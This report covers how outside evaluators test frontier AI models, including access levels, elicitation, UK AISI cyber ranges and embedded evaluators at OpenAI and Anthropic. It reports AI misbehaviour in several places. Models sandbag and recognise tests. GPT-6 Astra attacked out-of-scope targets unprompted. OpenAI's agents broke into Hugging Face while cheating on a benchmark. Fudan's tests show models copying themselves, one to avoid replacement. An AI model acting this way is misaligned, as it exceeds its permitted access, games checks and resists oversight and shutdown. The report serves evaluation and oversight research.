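# Testing Frontier AI Models Before or After Release: Chinese Evaluators and the US and UK Institutes

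## What an evaluator can do before and after a model is released

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers run these tests on their own models. Government institutes, university groups, nonprofits and specialist firms run them too, mainly because a developer has an incentive to choose lenient test conditions and play down an alarming result.

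Outsiders can test a model before or after its release. Before release, they need the developer's permission, usually called pre-deployment access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have negotiated this access with American developers. After release, outsiders need no permission. They can query the model through its public API, a paid online interface to a model running on the provider's servers. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that make up the model), outsiders can also download them and run the model on their own machines. Chinese academic groups do most of their testing of frontier models (the most capable at the time) in these two ways.

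Two evaluators who test a model at the same time can have very different access to it, so when a model is tested matters less than it seems.

### Five levels of access

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of AI companies by a US nonprofit, includes a survey question about the highest level of technical access developers gave outside testers before release. The five possible answers range from shallow to deep access.

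1. The ordinary API with its filters on. The evaluator sees what any user sees. This is the right level for measuring the product, meaning the model together with its safeguards, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, makes the point that such tests are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. It is a bad level for measuring ability, since a blocked answer and an ignorant answer both score zero.

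2. The API with its filters off. Filters are separate programs that screen prompts and answers. Without them the evaluator tests the model itself, including whatever refusals the developer has trained into it. The difference between the scores with and without filters is an estimate of how much the filters protect.

3. A helpful-only model or a base model. The developer has trained a helpful-only model to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. A base model has not yet had any training in how to respond to people. This is about as close to raw ability as an evaluator can get by asking questions.

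4. Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples that the evaluator chooses. The evaluator can train away leftover refusals, teach the model to use the test's tools, and see whether a few worked examples bring out an ability that prompting missed.

5. Full weights and internal activations, the intermediate values that the model computes on its way to an answer. Here the evaluator can look for knowledge that never shows up in the answers, or change the internal values and watch what happens.

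Researchers often compress these levels into black-box, grey-box and white-box access, a split that goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Black-box access covers the first three levels. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data and partial views of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. With those probabilities, an evaluator can estimate a success rate directly instead of sampling many answers, as a black-box tester must. White-box access is the fifth level plus full control over how fine-tuning works.

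Anyone who downloads open weights has levels four and five at once, with no usage cap and no contract. But they lack information about the training data, the results of internal tests, and earlier checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), which only the developer has. If they want a helpful-only version, they usually have to make one.

### Elicitation, and why a score is a lower bound

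Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, larger budgets, repeated attempts or further training. In its guidelines, METR (2024), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, gave three reasons for it. Someone may modify the model later, particularly if its weights are public or stolen. Some of a model's many users will find prompts that the evaluator did not think of. And a developer might have tuned the model to fail the specific test tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability.

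METR's guidelines sort failures by how easily an evaluator could fix them. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. "Spurious" failures, such as software bugs that cut off half the instructions, have an easy one. METR also counts ethical refusals as spurious, because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them. It recommends that evaluators fix spurious failures and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. A middle class covers failures whose fixes help on some tasks and hurt on others. METR called all this informed guesswork, and at the time it had not carried out a full evaluation using its method.

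A model that completes a task can do it, provided that it had not memorised the solution and did not cheat, but a failure shows only that the model fails with the prompts, tools and budget it was given. A score is therefore a lower bound on ability, and how far it falls below the model's true ability depends on the effort put into the test.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI measured how a model's scores change with the number of tokens it can use (a token is a word or a piece of one). They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, let them submit answers repeatedly, and compared the scores with those at the budgets that published evaluations typically use. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens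 added about 12 percentage points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million also added about 12. On HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations, a far larger budget added 0.3.

The FrontierMath average is somewhat uncertain because it comes from 12 problems and has a spread of about 11 points. The scoring was also lenient, since an attempt counted as solved if any of its submissions was correct. When the team scored only the first or last submission of models that got no feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. But the cybersecurity data are the most relevant to dangerous capabilities, and they show the same pattern. On 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models that UK AISI had tested were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. Running five attempts at each puzzle to that cap would take almost 18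 billion tokens per model, which is expensive for an outsider paying the public price. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually score higher at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks, so a small fixed budget may understate the newest models' abilities most.

Refusals can do as much damage to a score as a small budget. Here is a toy example with invented numbers. A model is able to solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but it refuses half of the 100, at random, because they look harmful. It attempts 50, solves 60% of those, and scores 30%:

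score = ability × (1 − refusal rate) = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

A tester who looks only at the 30% may well conclude that the model can't do most of the tasks.

A more careful tester reads the transcripts and counts 30 tasks solved, 20 failed and 50 refused. Dividing the solved tasks by the attempted ones gives 60%, which is correct only because the refusals in this example are random. Real refusals probably cluster on the most harmful tasks, and the model might be unusually good or bad at those. From the counts alone, the tester can say that ability lies between 30%, if the model would have failed every task it refused, and 80%, if it would have solved them all. Testing a helpful-only version of the model replaces that range with a single figure. It also helps with refusals that look like ordinary failures. METR's list of "refusal-like" failures includes doing part of a task and suggesting that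 somebody else finish it, which a hurried tester would mark as wrong.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports something close to the toy example in real tests of small open-weight models, including Llama-3.1-8B, on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The models answered many questions correctly in multiple-choice form but refused them when the researchers removed the options. A tester who used only the open questions could have mistaken refusal for ignorance, and the multiple-choice form alone would have shown little about whether the models refuse in ordinary use.

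Sandbagging, where a model underperforms without refusing, is harder to catch. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) covers two artificial versions, one in which the prompt instructs the model to do badly and one in which researchers train the model to answer correctly only when the prompt contains a trigger string. Fine-tuning on a small number of correct demonstrations is a strong remedy and the most widely used one. The paper's own method intervenes on selected attention heads, components inside the model that pass information between words. It brings out the hidden ability with little effect on accuracy when the model is not sandbagging. An evaluator with an ordinary API can use neither method. The experimenters knew there was sandbagging to find, so the results show what deep access makes possible but not how often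 models sandbag.

### Timing and depth are separate

Before release, a tester may get a filtered API for a few days, on a checkpoint that the developer is still changing. After release, a tester with open weights can fine-tune the model, inspect it and repeat every experiment for months. If the model is closed, however, a tester after release has only the public API, and a tester before release can have more access. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model produces before its answer.

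*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to describe what outside testers usually get. It draws on the published reports of developers and evaluators, and treats model access, information about the model, and testing time separately.

They found that evaluators mostly have black-box access, sometimes including the chain of thought. No outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. OpenAI had previously allowed fine-tuning on custom data, which is a precedent for grey-box access.

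They found that evaluators get little information and often can't verify it. This matters when a model doesn't answer a question, because an evaluator who can read the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) can tell whether the model was instructed not to answer or lacked the ability. No company appeared to have disclosed more than a high-level account of its training data.

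Evaluators were most clearly short of time. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious problems, because they can't build new tests or rerun the ones that broke.

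Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which pair black-, grey- and white-box access with increasing amounts of information. Even AL1 gives evaluators at least 20 business days. They argue that developers could clearly provide AL2 today. Greater access can cause problems, however. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, a helpful-only model is dangerous in the wrong hands, and a longer window can delay a release or leave evaluators with a version that differs from the one released. Charnock and colleagues expect contracts and controlled interfaces to handle most of these problems. That seems plausible for grey-box access, given the precedents, but nobody outside the developers has tested it for white-box access to closed models. More time and documentation also do not make up for limited access to the model itself, because some hidden behaviours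 are very hard to find from outside the model.

The developers' answers to the Future of Life Institute mostly fit this picture. In the July 2026 edition, OpenAI and Meta reported that the deepest access they gave was to helpful-only or base models, and Google DeepMind reported an API with filters off. Anthropic named UK AISI as a tester but left the access question blank. No developer reported giving access to fine-tuning or weights. OpenAI and Google DeepMind put the longest continuous access at between two and three weeks, short of the EU figure. All three companies that answered the question on query volume said they capped it, at higher limits than the public gets. OpenAI added that outside pre-release tests finished only after broad internal deployment, when its staff were already using the model.

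Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said in that edition that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, but its earlier answers were quite different. In the July 2025 round, the company (then Zhipu AI) told the Future of Life Institute that testers had an API with filters off for more than three weeks. It would not name the testers, and it also wrote "We intend to share our model", which reads as if testing had not yet happened. In the next round, it reported giving the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a body under China's industry ministry, helpful-only or base-model access without query limits (Future of Life Institute, 2025). On paper, this access was less restricted than any the American companies offered. xAI claimed more than five weeks of outside testing for Grok-4, also without naming testers. If true, this contradicts the finding by Charnock and colleagues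 that no frontier company appeared to have allowed more than 20 business days. No one has checked any of these self-reports.

More recent accounts from testers suggest that conditions are getting worse. Some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, July 2026) that they now had days where they used to have weeks, and that they often shared a single rate-limited connection with other testers. Models that recognise when they are being tested are a problem for evaluators both before and after release, because good behaviour in a test is then weaker evidence of how the model will behave in use.

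### Elicitation, timeliness, influence

Readers can compare tests that differ this much partly by asking how fully the evaluators could draw out the model's abilities. That depends on the evaluators' level of access, budget, skill and time.

Publication lag is the number of days between a model's release and the publication of an outside evaluation of it. It is a useful measure of how soon evaluators could report. If the lag is months long, a stronger model may already have replaced the one tested.

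Who can act on a test result depends on when the model is tested. Before release, the developer can delay the model, retrain it or add safeguards. After release through an API, the provider can still tighten its filters or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, and users, companies and governments can only prepare for what the model can do.

Evaluators that gain influence over a developer tend to give up some freedom to publish. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that pre-release results fall under a non-disclosure agreement and need its approval, whereas anyone may publish tests they run on the released model. Some findings by CAISI and UK AISI stay internal, which OpenAI says is those evaluators' preference. METR had deep access for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's communications and legal team reviewed the evaluation before it was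 published.

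## How the US and UK institutes test American models before release

CAISI and UK AISI are government bodies, but neither can order a company to hand over an unreleased model. Like METR, they get models by agreement with the developer, which can refuse or offer less than they ask for.

### The agreements

CAISI announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

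NIST's May announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives the fullest official description of what CAISI receives. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent body within the Commerce Department. Developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals don't hide abilities relevant to national security. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of national-security specialists. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

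An academic group can't reproduce the classified part of the institutes' testing. With downloaded weights, it can remove a model's refusals and run the model for months, but some of the most informative questions about weapons are probably restricted to staff with security clearances.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased, but NIST didn't say how many took place before release. The agreements also cover testing after release, and NIST gave the figure straight after a sentence about evaluations before release, assessments after release and other research. NIST didn't list the models either, or say how long CAISI had with each. If the count starts in August 2024, it comes to about two a month, which suggests a mix of quick checks and longer studies.

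Testing has remained voluntary while the politics around it have changed. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in June 2026 for the government to examine frontier models before their public release. In late September he told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and by late November CAISI had a new name, given on NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The page lists duties that include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. CAISSI is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help secure American dominance of international standards.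 These last two duties make it partly an advocate for the companies whose models it tests. That doesn't make its measurements wrong, but it is a reason to want the results published.

UK AISI negotiates its own access, separately from CAISI, and what is publicly known about the arrangements comes mostly from individual tests. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had worked with both institutes, and that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported outside tests on early checkpoints since GPT-4. Anthropic gave UK AISI early access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The UK institute has run the same cyber tests since 2023, so it can compare new models directly with older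 ones. It also published detailed scores for Mythos Preview, whereas NIST's May announcement gives only a total.

### Claude Mythos Preview, tested twice

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but held it back from general release, saying it was too powerful. UK AISI published its first results on the model the same month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, without stating when it had received the model.

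UK AISI used two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag puzzles, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden string. With up to 50 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. These puzzles test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to chain many skills across several machines. The institute therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model attacks from start to finish.

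One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, from reconnaissance to full control. UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all 10 attempts, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps.

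A long chain turns small differences in reliability into large differences in the final score. Suppose, unrealistically, that every step succeeds independently with the same probability p and that the model gets no second try. The chance of finishing is then

p³²

A model needs to succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time to finish 30% of its runs, and about 98.4% of the time to finish 60%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of completed attacks. Real steps differ in difficulty and models can retry, but the effect should still hold, and it is one reason results on ranges can jump between versions of a model.

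UK AISI qualified its April result. It had directed the model to attack and given it network access. The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable business systems once someone had gained access to the network, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure shows little about its skill with industrial systems.

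The scores are also lower bounds, because each attempt on the ranges had a budget of 100 million tokens and performance was still rising at that limit.

On 13 May, five weeks after the launch, UK AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). No model had completed the "Cooling Tower" range before.

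The newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at "The Last Ones", up from 3 of 10 for the older one, but with so few attempts this is weak evidence of improvement when taken alone. The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, at about 7% to 65% for 3 in 10 and 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. If the checkpoints were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, the newer one would get six or more of them about 18% of the time. The first completions of "Cooling Tower" and the direction of the wider trend make a real improvement more likely, but its size is uncertain.

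The difference between a 30% and a 60% success rate may not matter much to someone planning defences. An attacker who can try three times succeeds at least once in about 66% of cases at the lower rate and 94% at the higher, and either figure would worry the owner of a vulnerable network. Both would be lower against real defenders, because a failed first attempt might give the intruder away.

The two tests also show what can go wrong when evaluators test one version and the developer ships another. Both checkpoints were called Mythos Preview, but the scores available in late April, 3 in 10 on one range and a failure on the other, no longer described the newest version by mid-May. Under a rule requiring only one test per named model, the newer checkpoint could go untested. Giving evaluators the launch candidate as well as early checkpoints, as OpenAI says it did for o3, helps if there is enough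 time to rerun the tests. A provider can keep changing a model behind an API after launch, so a result can become outdated without outsiders noticing. Test results for open weights stay valid for the downloaded file because it doesn't change.

Rapid progress makes test results go out of date sooner. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. It was unclear at the time whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

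### GPT-6 Astra without its cyber filters

UK AISI also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with OpenAI's filters for hacking-related content switched off. The Next Web reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). In a full simulation, the model sometimes attacked targets outside the scope of its task without being asked, and did so more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

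"The Last Ones", a cyber range, measures what a model can do when a person tells it to attack, while the Astra test partly examined what a model does unprompted. Customers use the model with the classifiers on, so the Astra test can't directly show how often the released product would behave this way.

| Model tested by UK AISI | Access | Release | Publication of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | Early access, by April 2026 | Announced 7 April 2026, no general release | April 2026 |
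| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | By 13 May 2026 | No general release at the time of the test | 13 May 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before 3 September 2026 | Rollout to selected organisations from 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 |

The publication lag for Astra was 25 days. The institute's evaluators had early access to the model, but only OpenAI could read their findings before publication.

### Does early access bring influence?

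The usual argument for testing before release is that the developer can still change something. NIST says its agreements support "voluntary product improvements", but its May announcement includes no examples.

Most known examples of the institutes' tests leading to changes come from the developers, and most concern safeguards. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. It also said that UK AISI had sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering fixes. Anthropic said the same month that the institutes' attacks on its filters had led it to restructure them. These changes are useful, and a developer can make them in days or weeks without delaying a launch. Public cases of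 a government test leading a developer to retrain a model or postpone a release are much harder to find.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview but presented the restriction as its own judgement, and UK AISI's April post contains no recommendation to Anthropic about release. Its advice is for organisations that might be attacked, and covers familiar measures such as regular security updates, access controls and comprehensive logging. The test was still useful as a check on Anthropic, because a company gets publicity from calling its own product too powerful to sell. Stephenson Harwood notes that governments thought they needed independent verification, which UK AISI could supply within weeks because it had the model early. The test's publicly traceable influence was therefore mainly on governments and defenders, and much less on Anthropic.

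Evaluators have little bargaining power, which limits their influence in ways that are rarely documented. Developers participate voluntarily, so a tester who annoys one may not get its next model. Testing time is also often short. UK AISI, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an unequal balance of power between evaluators and companies, with no uniform rules to correct it.

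There is direct evidence that worry about future access affects what evaluators write. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the two groups stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They had changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. OpenAI redacted non-public information, but the evaluators said nothing else that mattered to their conclusions was removed.

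METR had accepted a similar condition for its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Companies gave METR their most capable internal models, raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

Government institutes have somewhat more leverage than nonprofits. They don't need a company's money, and a company that hopes to sell to the state has reasons to cooperate. But those reasons are political and commercial, and the administration that CAISI serves has repeatedly rejected broad federal legislation on AI. Other bodies hold the compulsory powers. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of several AI companies in the autumn, and lawyers expect it to compel testimony and documents, according to Baker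 Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). California has sued OpenAI over a series of alleged losses of control. Both actions came after the incidents.

### Embedded evaluators

The Hugging Face incident also exposed a gap in testing before release. The agents that broke in were running internally and trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, so a test of the launch candidate would have come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) argued that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, for example if the model sabotages the training of its successor. It added that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs, which evaluators cannot learn by querying the model. Its third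 concern was evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested.

The proposed remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access close to an employee's and can follow a model through training and internal use. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge on 12 September. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have editorial independence.

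The companies were less generous in the negotiations that followed. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak. The parties also discussed having company staff watch the embedded teams at work and barring an evaluator from working at two labs at once. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently softened its position in some of its talks. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted confidential information redacted but did not want approval over full texts.

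The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator inside a lab will learn things that a rival would pay for. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a lab treats as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. For example, a training method might be a trade secret and also the reason a model learned to cheat.

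Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty is new to this role, so the stricter terms would seem to apply to it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and already had a joint business group with Accenture. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial dealings with the labs they assess. In October Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had settled the standards for access, reporting and funding, and it was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

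Before the programme began, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which is a problem for a scheme that relies on conversations with staff.

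OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internals of models). According to the post, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can get checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers responsible, depending on the evaluation. The individual agreements are narrower and differ considerably.

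Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to work within OpenAI for four months, the longest stay that the organisations have made public. They will investigate whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their own or their successors' controls, whether evaluations can bring out such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

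Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that starts in early December. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will review how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). They will see raw chains of thought from a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model. They can ask OpenAI for more access, and Transluce will report its requests and which ones OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete report. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

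METR will carry out two assessments centred on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). One will cover alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend) and the other monitoring. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October. Goodfire will analyse models during training, primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish its findings.

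Critics compared the programme with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The blogger thezvi's view, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, seems the fairest. He welcomed a voluntary programme with credible partners and valuable questions, but said it doesn't meet the promise.

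More access wouldn't solve every problem either. The METR and Redwood team planned to spend two days at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation but spent six, over three visits. They received the more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after flagging gaps. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said have significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Six weeks is therefore not long for Transluce to work through a large number of transcripts.

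### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI, the developer of Grok) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor to assess them independently, and a board committee to review the audits and ensure that problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism and does not specify how the outside reviews should work.

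CAISI and UK AISI measure what a model can do, while an auditor under the accord checks whether the company's controls work as the company claims. Each could miss problems the other finds. For example, a company might monitor a model very well but underestimate its abilities, or know how dangerous a model is but leave half of its deployments unmonitored.

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the accord's signatories. The companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. These commitments are firmer than anything in the original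 page, but the companies still choose their own auditors.

OpenAI counts its embedded assessments towards its commitments under the accord. The accord's controls start during training, when models are still internal, but one of the four assessors, Transluce, cannot publish its results on internal-only models.

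## Fudan University's self-replication tests on downloaded models

CAISI and UK AISI test American models under agreements with the developers. Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai had no such agreements. They downloaded models that Meta, Alibaba and other companies had already published, and tested whether the models could copy themselves and keep the copies running.

Self-replication worries safety researchers because shutting down one copy of a misbehaving system would leave the others running. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, ministers named autonomous replication among the ways a system might evade human oversight. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on related skills and reported low risk. The Fudan group concluded that much weaker models could already replicate themselves.

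### The two studies

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They connected each model to an agent program that let it run commands on a computer, read the results and plan its next three steps. A one-sentence instruction told the system to replicate itself on the local device, without explaining how. A trial counted as a success if the system, with no human help, created a separate system that had the same functions and kept running.

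Llama replicated itself in 5 of 10 trials and Qwen in 9 of 10, and neither model refused in any trial. In three trials, Llama did not find a way to replicate. In one failed trial, the system shut down its own model server while trying to clear a suspected conflict, which ended the run. With only ten trials each, the 95% confidence intervals are wide: about 19% to 81% for Llama and 56% to nearly 100% for Qwen. But even a few successes show that a model can do the task, because a working copy doesn't appear by chance.

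The larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), covered 32 models from companies including Microsoft, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, with ten trials each. The task was also harder. The system had to log in to a simulated cloud service, obtain a second container (an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer), move its own files there, install missing software and start itself. It had two hours, or 40 minutes if the model had at most 30 billion parameters. A tester then sent the copy a greeting to check that it answered.

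Eleven of the 32 models replicated themselves at least once, according to the abstract and main results, although the discussion section gives nine. Mistral Large 2411 and Qwen2.5 32B had success rates of 70%, and Qwen2.5 14B, which runs on a mid-range PC, had 30%. Models with higher scores on LiveBench, a general benchmark, tended to succeed more often (a correlation of 0.69), and no model with an average score below about 39 succeeded. Failures are weaker evidence than successes, because a model that succeeds 26% of the time will still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time.

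The group also ran scenarios meant to show more threatening behaviour. In one, Qwen2.5 72B read a notice that a new version would replace it, and copied itself to another server. Pan and colleagues describe this as self-replication without explicit instructions, but the prompt had told the model to "try to maintain the system's persistent operation", which comes close to asking for it. They do not say how often the model copied itself in this scenario. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) later examined more directly whether agents replicate unasked.

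### What open weights allowed and what they ruled out

Since the models ran on Fudan's own machines, the group could record every command, reset the environment to the same state before each trial, and run as many trials as its hardware allowed. Its main experiments used servers with eight data-centre GPUs, which is a lot for a university group but far less than a developer has. The group could also build its own agent program and publish the design. It had criticised OpenAI and Google DeepMind for describing theirs too vaguely for anyone to reproduce their tests. No developer had to approve the experiments or read the papers before publication.

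The Fudan group could have fine-tuned the models and examined their internal activations, but it did neither. It acknowledged that further training might bring out more ability, though this would take considerable time and engineering work. The group's effort, rather than its access, therefore limited the success rates.

Open weights also determined which models the group could test, because a system can copy itself only if it can access its own weights. The weights of OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.0 stay on the companies' servers, so a "copied" agent would still call the same API and would stop when the company turned the service off. Pan and colleagues therefore left these models out, although these were the ones whose developers had reported low risk.

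Fudan's argument has a gap because its task differed from the developers' tasks. The group reasoned that if weaker models could replicate while o1 and Gemini failed on parts of the job, the developers had probably not elicited their models' full ability. But OpenAI had asked o1 to set up a server running Mistral 7B, another company's model, and to build a second server that checked its users through the Bitcoin network. Fudan's systems started in a folder that held their own weights and the scripts for launching them. The weaker models may have done better because of Fudan's agent program or because the task was easier in this respect. The group didn't run its test on any closed model, so the results can't separate the two explanations.

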